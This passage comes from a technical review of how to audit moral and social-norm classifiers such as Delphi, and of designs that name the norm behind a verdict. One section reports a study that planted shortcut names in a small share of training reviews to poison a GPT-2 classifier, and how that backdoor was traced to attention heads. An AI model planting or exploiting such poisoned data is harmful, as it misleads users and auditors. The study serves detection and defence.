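Jiang and colleagues wrote 38 templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and filled each with 213 social and demographic groups, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so they counted any disagreement by Delphi as a failure. They also ran a version of each prompt with the word "should".

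| Wording | Delphi | Delphi+ (after the repair) |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor people have the right to own property" | 1.3% failures | 0.7% |
| "Poor people should have the right to own property" | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the first version, Delphi failed on about 105 prompts. The failure rate was highest, at 6.07%, for socioeconomic groups, which included rich people as well as poor and homeless people. Delphi had no failures for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

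Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding "should" helped because Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the current state of the world. If so, some of the 1.3% may reflect actual conditions rather than prejudice. For example, it may be accurate to say that people in North Korea don't "have" a certain right. This explanation is less convincing for poor people's right to own property, which they have in most countries.

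Another weakness of the test is that "agree" is the correct answer to every prompt. A classifier that agreed with any sentence containing "the right to" would get a perfect score, so the zero for gender is weak evidence. Adding statements the classifier should reject, such as "women have the right to read other people's letters", would reveal this shortcut. The zero also doesn't show whether Delphi would judge a man and a woman differently for the same outburst at work.

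To repair Delphi, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 user queries from its public demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these labels and the Norm Bank.

Failures on the first wording fell from about 105 to about 57. Users' queries are very different from the test's templates, so Delphi+ probably learned something more general than the right answers to this test. Still, more than half of the failures remained after a large, well-targeted effort.

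A lower failure rate also doesn't show what else the new training changed. If the old and new versions are each right on 92.8% of test items, they could give different answers on up to 14.4% of them, because the new version may fix every old mistake and make as many new ones. An auditor should therefore run both versions on the same scenarios and read the outputs that changed.

Probing finds only problems that testers think to look for. Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. A team that doesn't know the custom has no reason to include it in a test.

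### Which words mattered

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, usually each word, by how much it contributed to a particular output. If "library" scores high when a classifier calls loud speech rude, the word looks like a trigger.

Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, which means that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

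Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average f(baseline)

Here Φⱼ is the score of word j. The scores can add up correctly without being informative, as two invented classifiers show. The table gives the probability each assigns to "rude".

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "loudly" only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "library" only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

SHAP averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. In A, "loudly" adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. In B, it adds 0.4 either way, so its score is also 0.4. "Library" scores 0.4 in both classifiers too, for a total of 0.8 in each. But A rates loud speech as rude only in libraries, while B gives it a 50% probability of being rude anywhere. An auditor could see this difference by running both classifiers on "speaking loudly" alone.

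In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. Roughly, these methods score each feature independently of the others when features don't interact. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times.

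The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every attribution is wrong. It also assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few possible values. That extension fits replacing a word with one of many others better than it fits deleting the word.

Experiments on text also give reasons to be cautious about attribution scores. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on meaningless sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels, so no symbol or position carried information about the label. The six attribution methods they tested still systematically scored some symbols or positions higher than others. In one classifier, a simple gradient method gave much higher scores to the start of the text, while Integrated Gradients scored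 full stops higher than commas. Some of this bias may come from the classifiers rather than the methods, but an auditor who sees only the scores can't tell the two sources apart.

Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are accurate either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied several methods to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, during sentiment classification. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the changes measured when the features were switched off or strengthened.

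Results are more favourable in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which compares five methods of scoring words on 100 inputs to a small decision model. Three of them, including a version of SHAP, identified words whose deletion affected the model's output more than deleting random words did. The scores can therefore help an auditor choose which words to test. But texts with missing words are unlike most models' training data, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason why deletion-based explanations can be unfaithful.

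Auditors can test suspected triggers with edits that keep the text natural. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava automate this with a three-step program. First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program then runs a statistical test to find patterns that go with a particular label, and repeats the test on separate data. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's output changes.

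The last step matters because a classifier may not rely on a pattern that exists in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava used a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In this dataset, the word "never" tends to appear with the label "contradiction". Of the ten patterns they tested there, a BERT classifier relied on nine and a RoBERTa classifier on six. In a sentiment task, they found no patterns that the classifier relied on.

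For a norm classifier, the same procedure could test whether the word "library" by itself makes "rude" more likely. It would miss patterns that the language model doesn't propose or can't write as code. Even a correct list of trigger words doesn't identify the norm, since "library" could point to a norm about noise, food or late returns.

### Looking inside the network

A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Researchers can read these numbers or change them. To read them, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the scenario from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the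 activations and measure the effect on the output.

This works well when researchers know what they are looking for. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name always appeared with positive labels and another with negative ones. They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews, then swapped activations between texts with different names. The shortcut's effect came mainly from a few attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's. Switching off such heads greatly reduced the effect and barely changed the rest of the classification. But an auditor of a real norm classifier doesn't know in advance which shortcuts to look for.

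Research on moral concepts has no such list. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral norms. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one detail, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others etiquette, prudence, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

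In each of 14 open models, Liga and colleagues selected the ten attention heads that most affected moral answers. Removing these heads reduced a model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair of phrases was about morality or another kind of norm, such as manners. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them shrank the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads shrank it by 1–3%.

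The models contained information about the type of norm. Given five example sentences, they identified the annotators' category 81–92% of the time. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues removed this information from the activations or exchanged it for another category's. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs fell, but only by 2–11%. The information may also be present elsewhere in the network, so its full contribution could be larger. Still, a model's ability to classify a case as being about manners seems to be a poor guide to how it reached its verdict.

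Liga and colleagues also examined internal features that earlier steps had marked as moral and found that most responded to the word "morally" in the prompt. An auditor who labelled such a feature "moral concern" would be wrong, because it detects a word.

These experiments cover five broad kinds of norm in general language models with up to 14 billion weights. Nobody has yet used such methods to list the specific norms in a classifier like Delphi. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* goes a little further by using separate probes for six types of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. The six types were distinguishable inside the models, but each probe fitted 2,049 numbers to only 64 sentences, so the exact relations between the types are uncertain.

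Researchers can also look for moral content in automatically generated descriptions of neurons. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's most active neurons on 54 moral prompts, along with descriptions of those neurons that another AI system had written. About 5% of the descriptions mentioned ethics. They warn that this small share does not mean ethics plays a small role in the model's answers, because they did not change any neurons and so did not measure how the neurons affect the answers.

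Changing activations can also show what a correction might do elsewhere. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed the average activations for scenarios about one type of concern, such as authority, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a direction, v, which they added to the model's activations, h, with adjustable strength α:

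h′ = h + αv

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily as α grew. Its answers about general values and political ideology also shifted, roughly in line with how these views correlate with moral concerns in people. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence of a shared structure. Adjusting a classifier to give authority norms more weight could therefore also change its political judgments.

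### Tracing an output to its training data

An auditor needs documentation of the training labels to learn whose judgments are reflected in an output. A useful record would contain the exact question the annotator answered, an anonymous identifier for the annotator, the date, and any later rewriting by a program. The auditor could then look up the labels for scenarios similar to a disputed one and see whether they came from fifty people or two.

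Such records are easily lost when researchers combine datasets. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the people who annotated the Norm Bank's source datasets, so they reported whatever demographics the source papers provided.

Finding similar labels doesn't prove that they caused the output. The direct test is to train the classifier again without them:

influence of G on s = p(s | all data) − p(s | all data except G)

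Here G is a group of labels and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to its original output for scenario s. Delphi took 72 hours to train. Retraining it once to test each of its 1.39 million training items would take more than 11,000 years on the same hardware, and the effect of a single item would probably be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

Leaving out larger groups of items is more practical. Retraining without each of the four source datasets in turn would take 12 days, and retraining without each of Social Chemistry's 137 workers would take a little over a year. Faster methods estimate an item's influence from the trained model without retraining it, but an auditor should check their estimates against a few real retraining runs.

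Retraining can also show that the removed labels weren't responsible for a judgment. If Delphi still classified loud speech in a library as rude after being retrained without any labels about libraries, the judgment might come from labels about similar places or from the text used to train its language model. Nobody asked the people who wrote that text to judge anything, and an auditor can't easily identify them.

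Reading a random sample of the training data is not enough to find harmful labels, because a few can have a large effect. When Eshuijs and colleagues put names in 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews, or about 75, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label. When 1% of the training reviews contained names, the classifier relied on them almost completely. A random sample of 500 reviews would contain only one or two of the 75, and an auditor would have no reason to suspect them.

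### The same verdict for different reasons

In one item that Machidon and colleagues gave to people and language models, one character asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and the other answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators explained that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model's main reason was that it was morally wrong.

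This difference recurred throughout the items about duties. Human annotators most often chose the reason that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Whether an excuse bears on a duty is close to whether a norm applies, so the models may be responding more to something bad in the scenario than to whether the norm applies.

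Suppose someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay the rental company for this car?", and the driver replies, "No, I stole it from my neighbour." The theft is wrong, but it is a good reason for not owing a rental fee. A classifier that rejects any excuse involving theft would judge the toll booth case correctly but get this one wrong.

Accuracy doesn't reveal which models have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority about equally often, but Claude's reasons were considerably closer to people's.

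The human reasons came from only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, so they are not a standard that every model should match. Machidon and colleagues also stress that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of how it reached its verdict. The toll-booth models, for example, may have written "morally wrong" after reaching the verdict in some other way.

Researchers have hardly tested this connection. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications were the real reasons for the verdicts. A rule that a classifier writes beside its verdict may therefore be sensible and relevant but have had no effect on the verdict.

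An auditor can test whether a classifier's stated reason explains its verdict by changing the scenario. Suppose the classifier calls loud speech in a library rude and cites the library's norm of quiet. The auditor can move the scene to a disused library, where that norm shouldn't apply. If the verdict stays the same, either the norm wasn't the reason or the classifier misjudged when the norm applies. In both cases, users shouldn't rely on the explanation.

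### Is human judgment any easier to read?

Defenders of learned classifiers can reply that human moral judgment is opaque too. Dasdan and colleagues summarise the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people judge by rapid intuition and produce their reasons afterwards. Machidon and colleagues found that people also differ a lot in the reasons they give. If opacity ruled out a classifier, it would seem to rule out moderators and juries as well.

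No person can give a complete account of how they reached a judgment, which is a good reply to anyone who demands one for a classifier's output. In some respects a classifier is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can give it 8,094 prompts in a row, repeat a scenario with one word changed, or switch off ten attention heads. A human moderator would remember the earlier version of the scenario, and that memory could affect the second answer.

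But the reasons a person gives can be useful even if they don't describe how the person actually decided. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable when it expresses considerations that the speaker would treat as equally binding in similar cases. A moderator who removes a post under the rule "no advertising" commits to removing the next advertisement too. If the moderator leaves it up, users can point out the inconsistency and ask for an explanation or a reversal. A classifier's verdict alone creates no such commitment, and a written rule creates one only if the classifier's other outputs follow it.

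Human errors are also more varied than a classifier's. If two moderators each independently overlook a norm in 5% of cases, both overlook it in only 0.25%. Running the same classifier twice on the same text doesn't help, because it overlooks the norm both times. The real advantage of a second moderator is smaller, because moderators from similar backgrounds share some blind spots, but a forum can increase it by recruiting people from different backgrounds. A company that uses one classifier on a thousand forums repeats the same omissions on all of them.

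The comparison with people therefore supports a weaker requirement than full transparency. A classifier should identify the norm behind its output, and auditors should be able to confirm that this norm predicts the classifier's outputs in other cases.

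## Designs that show which norm was applied

Some systems produce a norm separately, before the verdict, so an auditor can read it. They differ mainly in who or what decides that the norm is relevant. People decide this in the most readable designs, and another opaque model does in the most flexible ones.

### A driving principle learned from six cases

A program can learn a readable principle from very few cases if people first describe each case in numbers. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) did this with ethicists in four domains. In one, the question is whether a car should take control from its driver. The ethicists score both options on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. A score is positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

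In one case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicists would leave the driver in control.

| Duty | Driver keeps control | Car takes control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The program learns only from the differences. It starts with a principle that accepts every choice, right or wrong, and raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects all the wrong choices. If this also excludes a right choice, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. After six cases, one option counts as better than the other if it meets any of these conditions:

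- It does better on staying in lane.
- It does better on preventing collisions.
- It does better on preventing imminent harm.
- It does better on the speed limit and is at most one point worse on imminent harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

A user can trace each condition back to the case that required it. Anyone can also check the list for mistakes by hand, which nobody could do with Delphi's weights. Suppose the driver is about to back into an empty parked car and nobody is at risk. Taking control is better under the second condition because it prevents a collision, but leaving the driver in control is better under the last condition, which doesn't mention collisions. So the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the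 principle.

Five ethicists then answered 28 questions from the four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the principles fit by design, so agreement on new cases could be lower.

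The program never receives a description of the scene, so a person has to notice that the destination is a hospital and turn that fact into a score for imminent harm. This step determines which duties are at stake, and people carry it out for every case.

### Norms taught in plain sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) replaces the scores with ordinary sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." The program turns each sentence into a frame with slots for the behaviour, the location, the evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and how common the behaviour is. "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" fill different slots, so the frame separates norms from habits, which NormBank's label "expected" does not do.

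When people give conflicting instructions, the program combines them using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for weighing uncertain evidence. Each statement puts a weight of 0.9 on one evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Suppose a bus driver and a sign both say that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say not to, and a stranger says that one should. An evaluation's combined weight is the chance that at least one statement supporting it holds while all the others are uncommitted:

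| Evaluation | Combined weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099 | 47.6% |
| Impermissible | (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099 | 47.6% |
| Obligatory | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009 | 4.3% |
| Undecided | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | 0.5% |

The result shows a near-even split, and the program stores which statement supports which answer. A majority label would lose both the split and the links between statements and answers. The equal weights are harder to defend, because the driver presumably knows the rules of the bus better than a passenger's friends do.

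Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that state a norm or a habit and 135 that don't. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions correctly. Every question was about something it had been taught, so this test shows that the program stores norms accurately, but not how well it handles new situations.

The program trains on only one hundred sentences, though it also relies on handwritten language rules and a large database of everyday concepts. Its frames cover single actions and locations. A frame for speaking loudly in a library has no slot for a fire, so it can't represent that exception to the norm.

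### Delphi's hybrid version

Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep Delphi's ability to judge free text while adding explicit principles. Their hybrid version works in four steps:

1. A program splits the event into parts, and GPT-3 writes paraphrases. Filters remove paraphrases that change the meaning.
2. Delphi judges the event, its paraphrases and its parts. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", supply further verdicts. To apply them, a language model called COMET suggests the event's likely motives and effects, and a program counts the morally loaded terms in these suggestions.
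3. The program links verdicts that contradict one another.
4. It looks for the most consistent set of verdicts and takes a majority vote within that set.

Step 4 maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the program keeps both verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other verdicts have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict lowers the total by its weight and raises it by one for each kept verdict that it contradicts. Dropping a verdict with a weight of 3 therefore raises the total only if it contradicts more than three kept verdicts.

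The paper's worked example is "shooting a bear to save your child".

| Source of the verdict | What it judges | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The whole event | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | "Defending your child by shooting a bear" | Neutral | 3 |
| Delphi | "Shooting a bear" | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi | "Save your child" | Positive | 1 |
| Rule on killing, first version | The event | Negative | 1 |
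| Rule on killing, second version | The event | Neutral | 1 |
| Rules on moral tone, law and pain | The event | Neutral (all three) | 1 each |

The final verdict is neutral. On its own, Delphi labeled this wording negative, even though it labels killing a bear to save a child "okay", so the extra verdicts corrected an inconsistency. But the example doesn't show that the search for a consistent set helped, because five of the nine verdicts are neutral and a majority vote would have given the same answer.

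An auditor can see that the two versions of the killing rule disagree, and can change or remove either one. But the auditor can't tell from Delphi's weights why it rated the original wording negatively. The rules are also less transparent than they look, because they depend on COMET's output about the event, and COMET is another neural network.

Compared with Delphi, the hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on adversarial cases and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. If these differences held in use, the hybrid would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 35% of inputs resembled the adversarial cases (2.0 / 5.7). The gain on adversarial cases may also be somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues took them from strongly charged demo queries that were difficult for Delphi. A different system will often do better on cases chosen for the first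 one's weaknesses.

### Writing norms before judging a story

Gert's ten principles barely cover sharing chores or arriving late. In *Social Norms-Grounded Machine Ethics in Complex Narrative Situation*, Shen, Geng and Jiang (2022) use a much larger source of norms, Social Chemistry. They first train a language model on its rules of thumb. For each sentence of a story, the model writes three to five norms, each consisting of an action and a judgment. Because the model generates norms instead of looking them up, it can cover situations that no annotator described, but it can also write norms that are irrelevant to the story.

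A second model, based on RoBERTa, estimates how relevant each norm is to its sentence. These scores set how strongly each norm changes the model's internal representation of the story, and the model then gives a verdict. Shen and colleagues tested the system on both *SCRUPLES* datasets (the Reddit anecdotes and the pairs of short actions).

| Test | Best comparison model (F1) | With norms (F1) |
|---|---|---|
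| Anecdotes, large RoBERTa | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Anecdotes, small RoBERTa | 33.9 | 35.1 |
| Dilemmas, large RoBERTa | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Dilemmas, small RoBERTa | 73.8 | 75.0 |

The 6.8-point gain in the first row probably overstates what the norms contribute. The small comparison model for anecdotes, which was trained on soft labels, outscored the large one, which wasn't. Compared with the small model, the norms added only 1.2 points. The norms therefore seem to improve accuracy a little, and they don't reduce it.

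Users can read the norms and their relevance scores, but these don't always explain the verdict. Shen and colleagues use an example from Social Chemistry in which the narrator punches a friend for stealing. In their view, the norms that betraying a friend is bad and that wanting revenge is okay support a verdict in the narrator's favour. Another reader could accept both norms and still blame the narrator, since wanting revenge is different from taking it. The verdict depends on how the second model internally weighs the norms against one another.

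Accuracy fell when Shen and colleagues removed whole parts of the system, such as the one that scores relevance. This is evidence that the parts help on average, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring norm decided any particular case.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A forum with its own rules doesn't need a model to supply the norms. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason in text and return a label. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, traditional classifiers usually need retraining when the policy changes, whereas developers using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy text.

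In the hardest classification test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model received several policies at once. Its answer counted as correct only if it chose the right label under every policy.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 46.3% |
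| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| Larger model before the policy training | 32.5% |

These scores understate the model's accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. The special training added almost 14 points for the larger model.

OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. This comparison is more than a year old and doesn't hold everywhere. The small rule-reading models by Samory and colleagues outperformed the 2021 classifiers on Reddit rules.

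Combining a written policy with a few decided cases, as with the model Jev, may be a good compromise. The policy's wording probably matters too, since OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes advice on how to write one and how long to make it.

An auditor can read the whole policy but can't see exactly how the model applies it. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. An auditor might therefore find a sensible label with reasoning that cites a rule the forum never adopted.

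Reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI adds another opaque step, using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal Safety Reasoner will assess. If a classifier misses a post, the model that reads the policy never receives it.

### A norm predictor for a planner

An agent in a home or on a street usually has no written policy for the situations it faces. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can complete a task while either following or breaking an unstated norm. For example, the agent might have to reach a bin across the road when there is a crosswalk nearby.

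The researchers trained NormPredictor, a model with two billion weights, to look at a scene and write a short cue about the relevant norm. The training set had only 1,100 computer-generated images. GPT-5.4 wrote the target texts, and the researchers screened them by hand. A separate planner, Gemini 3 Pro, then received the cue with the scene and the task.

| Information added for the planner | Norm followed | Norm followed and task completed |
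|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| NormPredictor's cue | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms from NormBank hardly improved compliance, but a description of the relevant facts that contained no norm tripled it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noticing the relevant evidence is harder for the planner than knowing the norms. The NormBank comparison supports this less than it appears to, because they didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. But the effect of describing the facts is good evidence, and it concerns the same step that ethicists perform by hand in GenEth.

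NormPredictor named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. The scenes came from eleven types of task, each with one norm, and the training images covered the same eleven types. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well NormPredictor would identify norms outside its training data.

The cue was also a poor guide to what the planner did. An auditor who read only the cues would have overestimated the planner's success in some scenes and underestimated it in others. In scenes where a friend's ball lay in someone's bedroom, 94% of the cues named the right norm, but the planner respected it and completed the task only 16% of the time. In scenes about other people's belongings, only 40% of the cues were right, yet the planner succeeded 64% of the time, so it must have succeeded without a correct cue in at least 24% of those scenes.

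### Whether the named norm explains the output

These designs need very different amounts of data, and their accuracy results are not directly comparable.

| Design | Readable part | Opaque or human part | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | The whole principle | Ethicists score each case | 6 driving cases | 88% agreement with ethicists |
| Norm frames | Each norm and its evidence | None in the frames, but people must state every norm | 100 taught sentences | 94 of 94 questions about taught norms |
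| Delphi hybrid | Every verdict and contradiction | Delphi and COMET | Delphi's 1.7 million items | +3.7 points on adversarial cases, −2.0 on ordinary ones |
| Norms written before the verdict | Norms and relevance scores | Writing and weighing the norms | Social Chemistry and about 24,000 to 28,000 judged items | +0.3 to +6.8 F1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The policy | Applying the policy | No new labels for a new policy | Can trail classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels |
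| NormPredictor | The cue | Writing the cue and acting on it | 1,100 images | Compliance up from 21.6% to 50.2% |

Such designs do not always solve the problem of opacity, because whether a named norm explains the output depends on what else the final step receives. GenEth's principle receives only the differences between scores, so the condition those differences meet is the reason for its answer. In the system by Shen and colleagues, the final model also receives the whole story, and Gemini 3 Pro receives the whole scene, so both can reach an answer without using the norm.

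Designers could prevent this by passing on only the norm and a few selected facts. The later decision would then have to rely on the norm, but it could not use any fact that the first step left out. If a first model reduces the library scene to "be quiet in a library" and "a man is shouting", the later steps have no information about the fire that would excuse his shouting.

When the final step receives everything, an auditor can change the norm and keep the scenario fixed. Zhao and colleagues effectively did this when they varied only the planner's cue. Compliance ranged from 21.6% to 70.4%, so the text of the cue influenced the planner on average. By contrast, misleading norms hardly changed the verdicts of the classifier Fitzgerald tested. For a classifier that reads a policy, the auditor can reverse one clause and check that the labels governed by that clause reverse while the others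 stay the same.

This test works only for norms that the system has named. If a model omits privacy from its list when someone repeats a friend's secret, there is no privacy norm to edit, and the listed norms may all look sensible. To find the omission, people have to read a sample of scenarios, write down which norms apply without seeing the model's list, and compare the two. So designs that need few labels for training still need careful applicability labels for testing, including enough cases of the rare norms.
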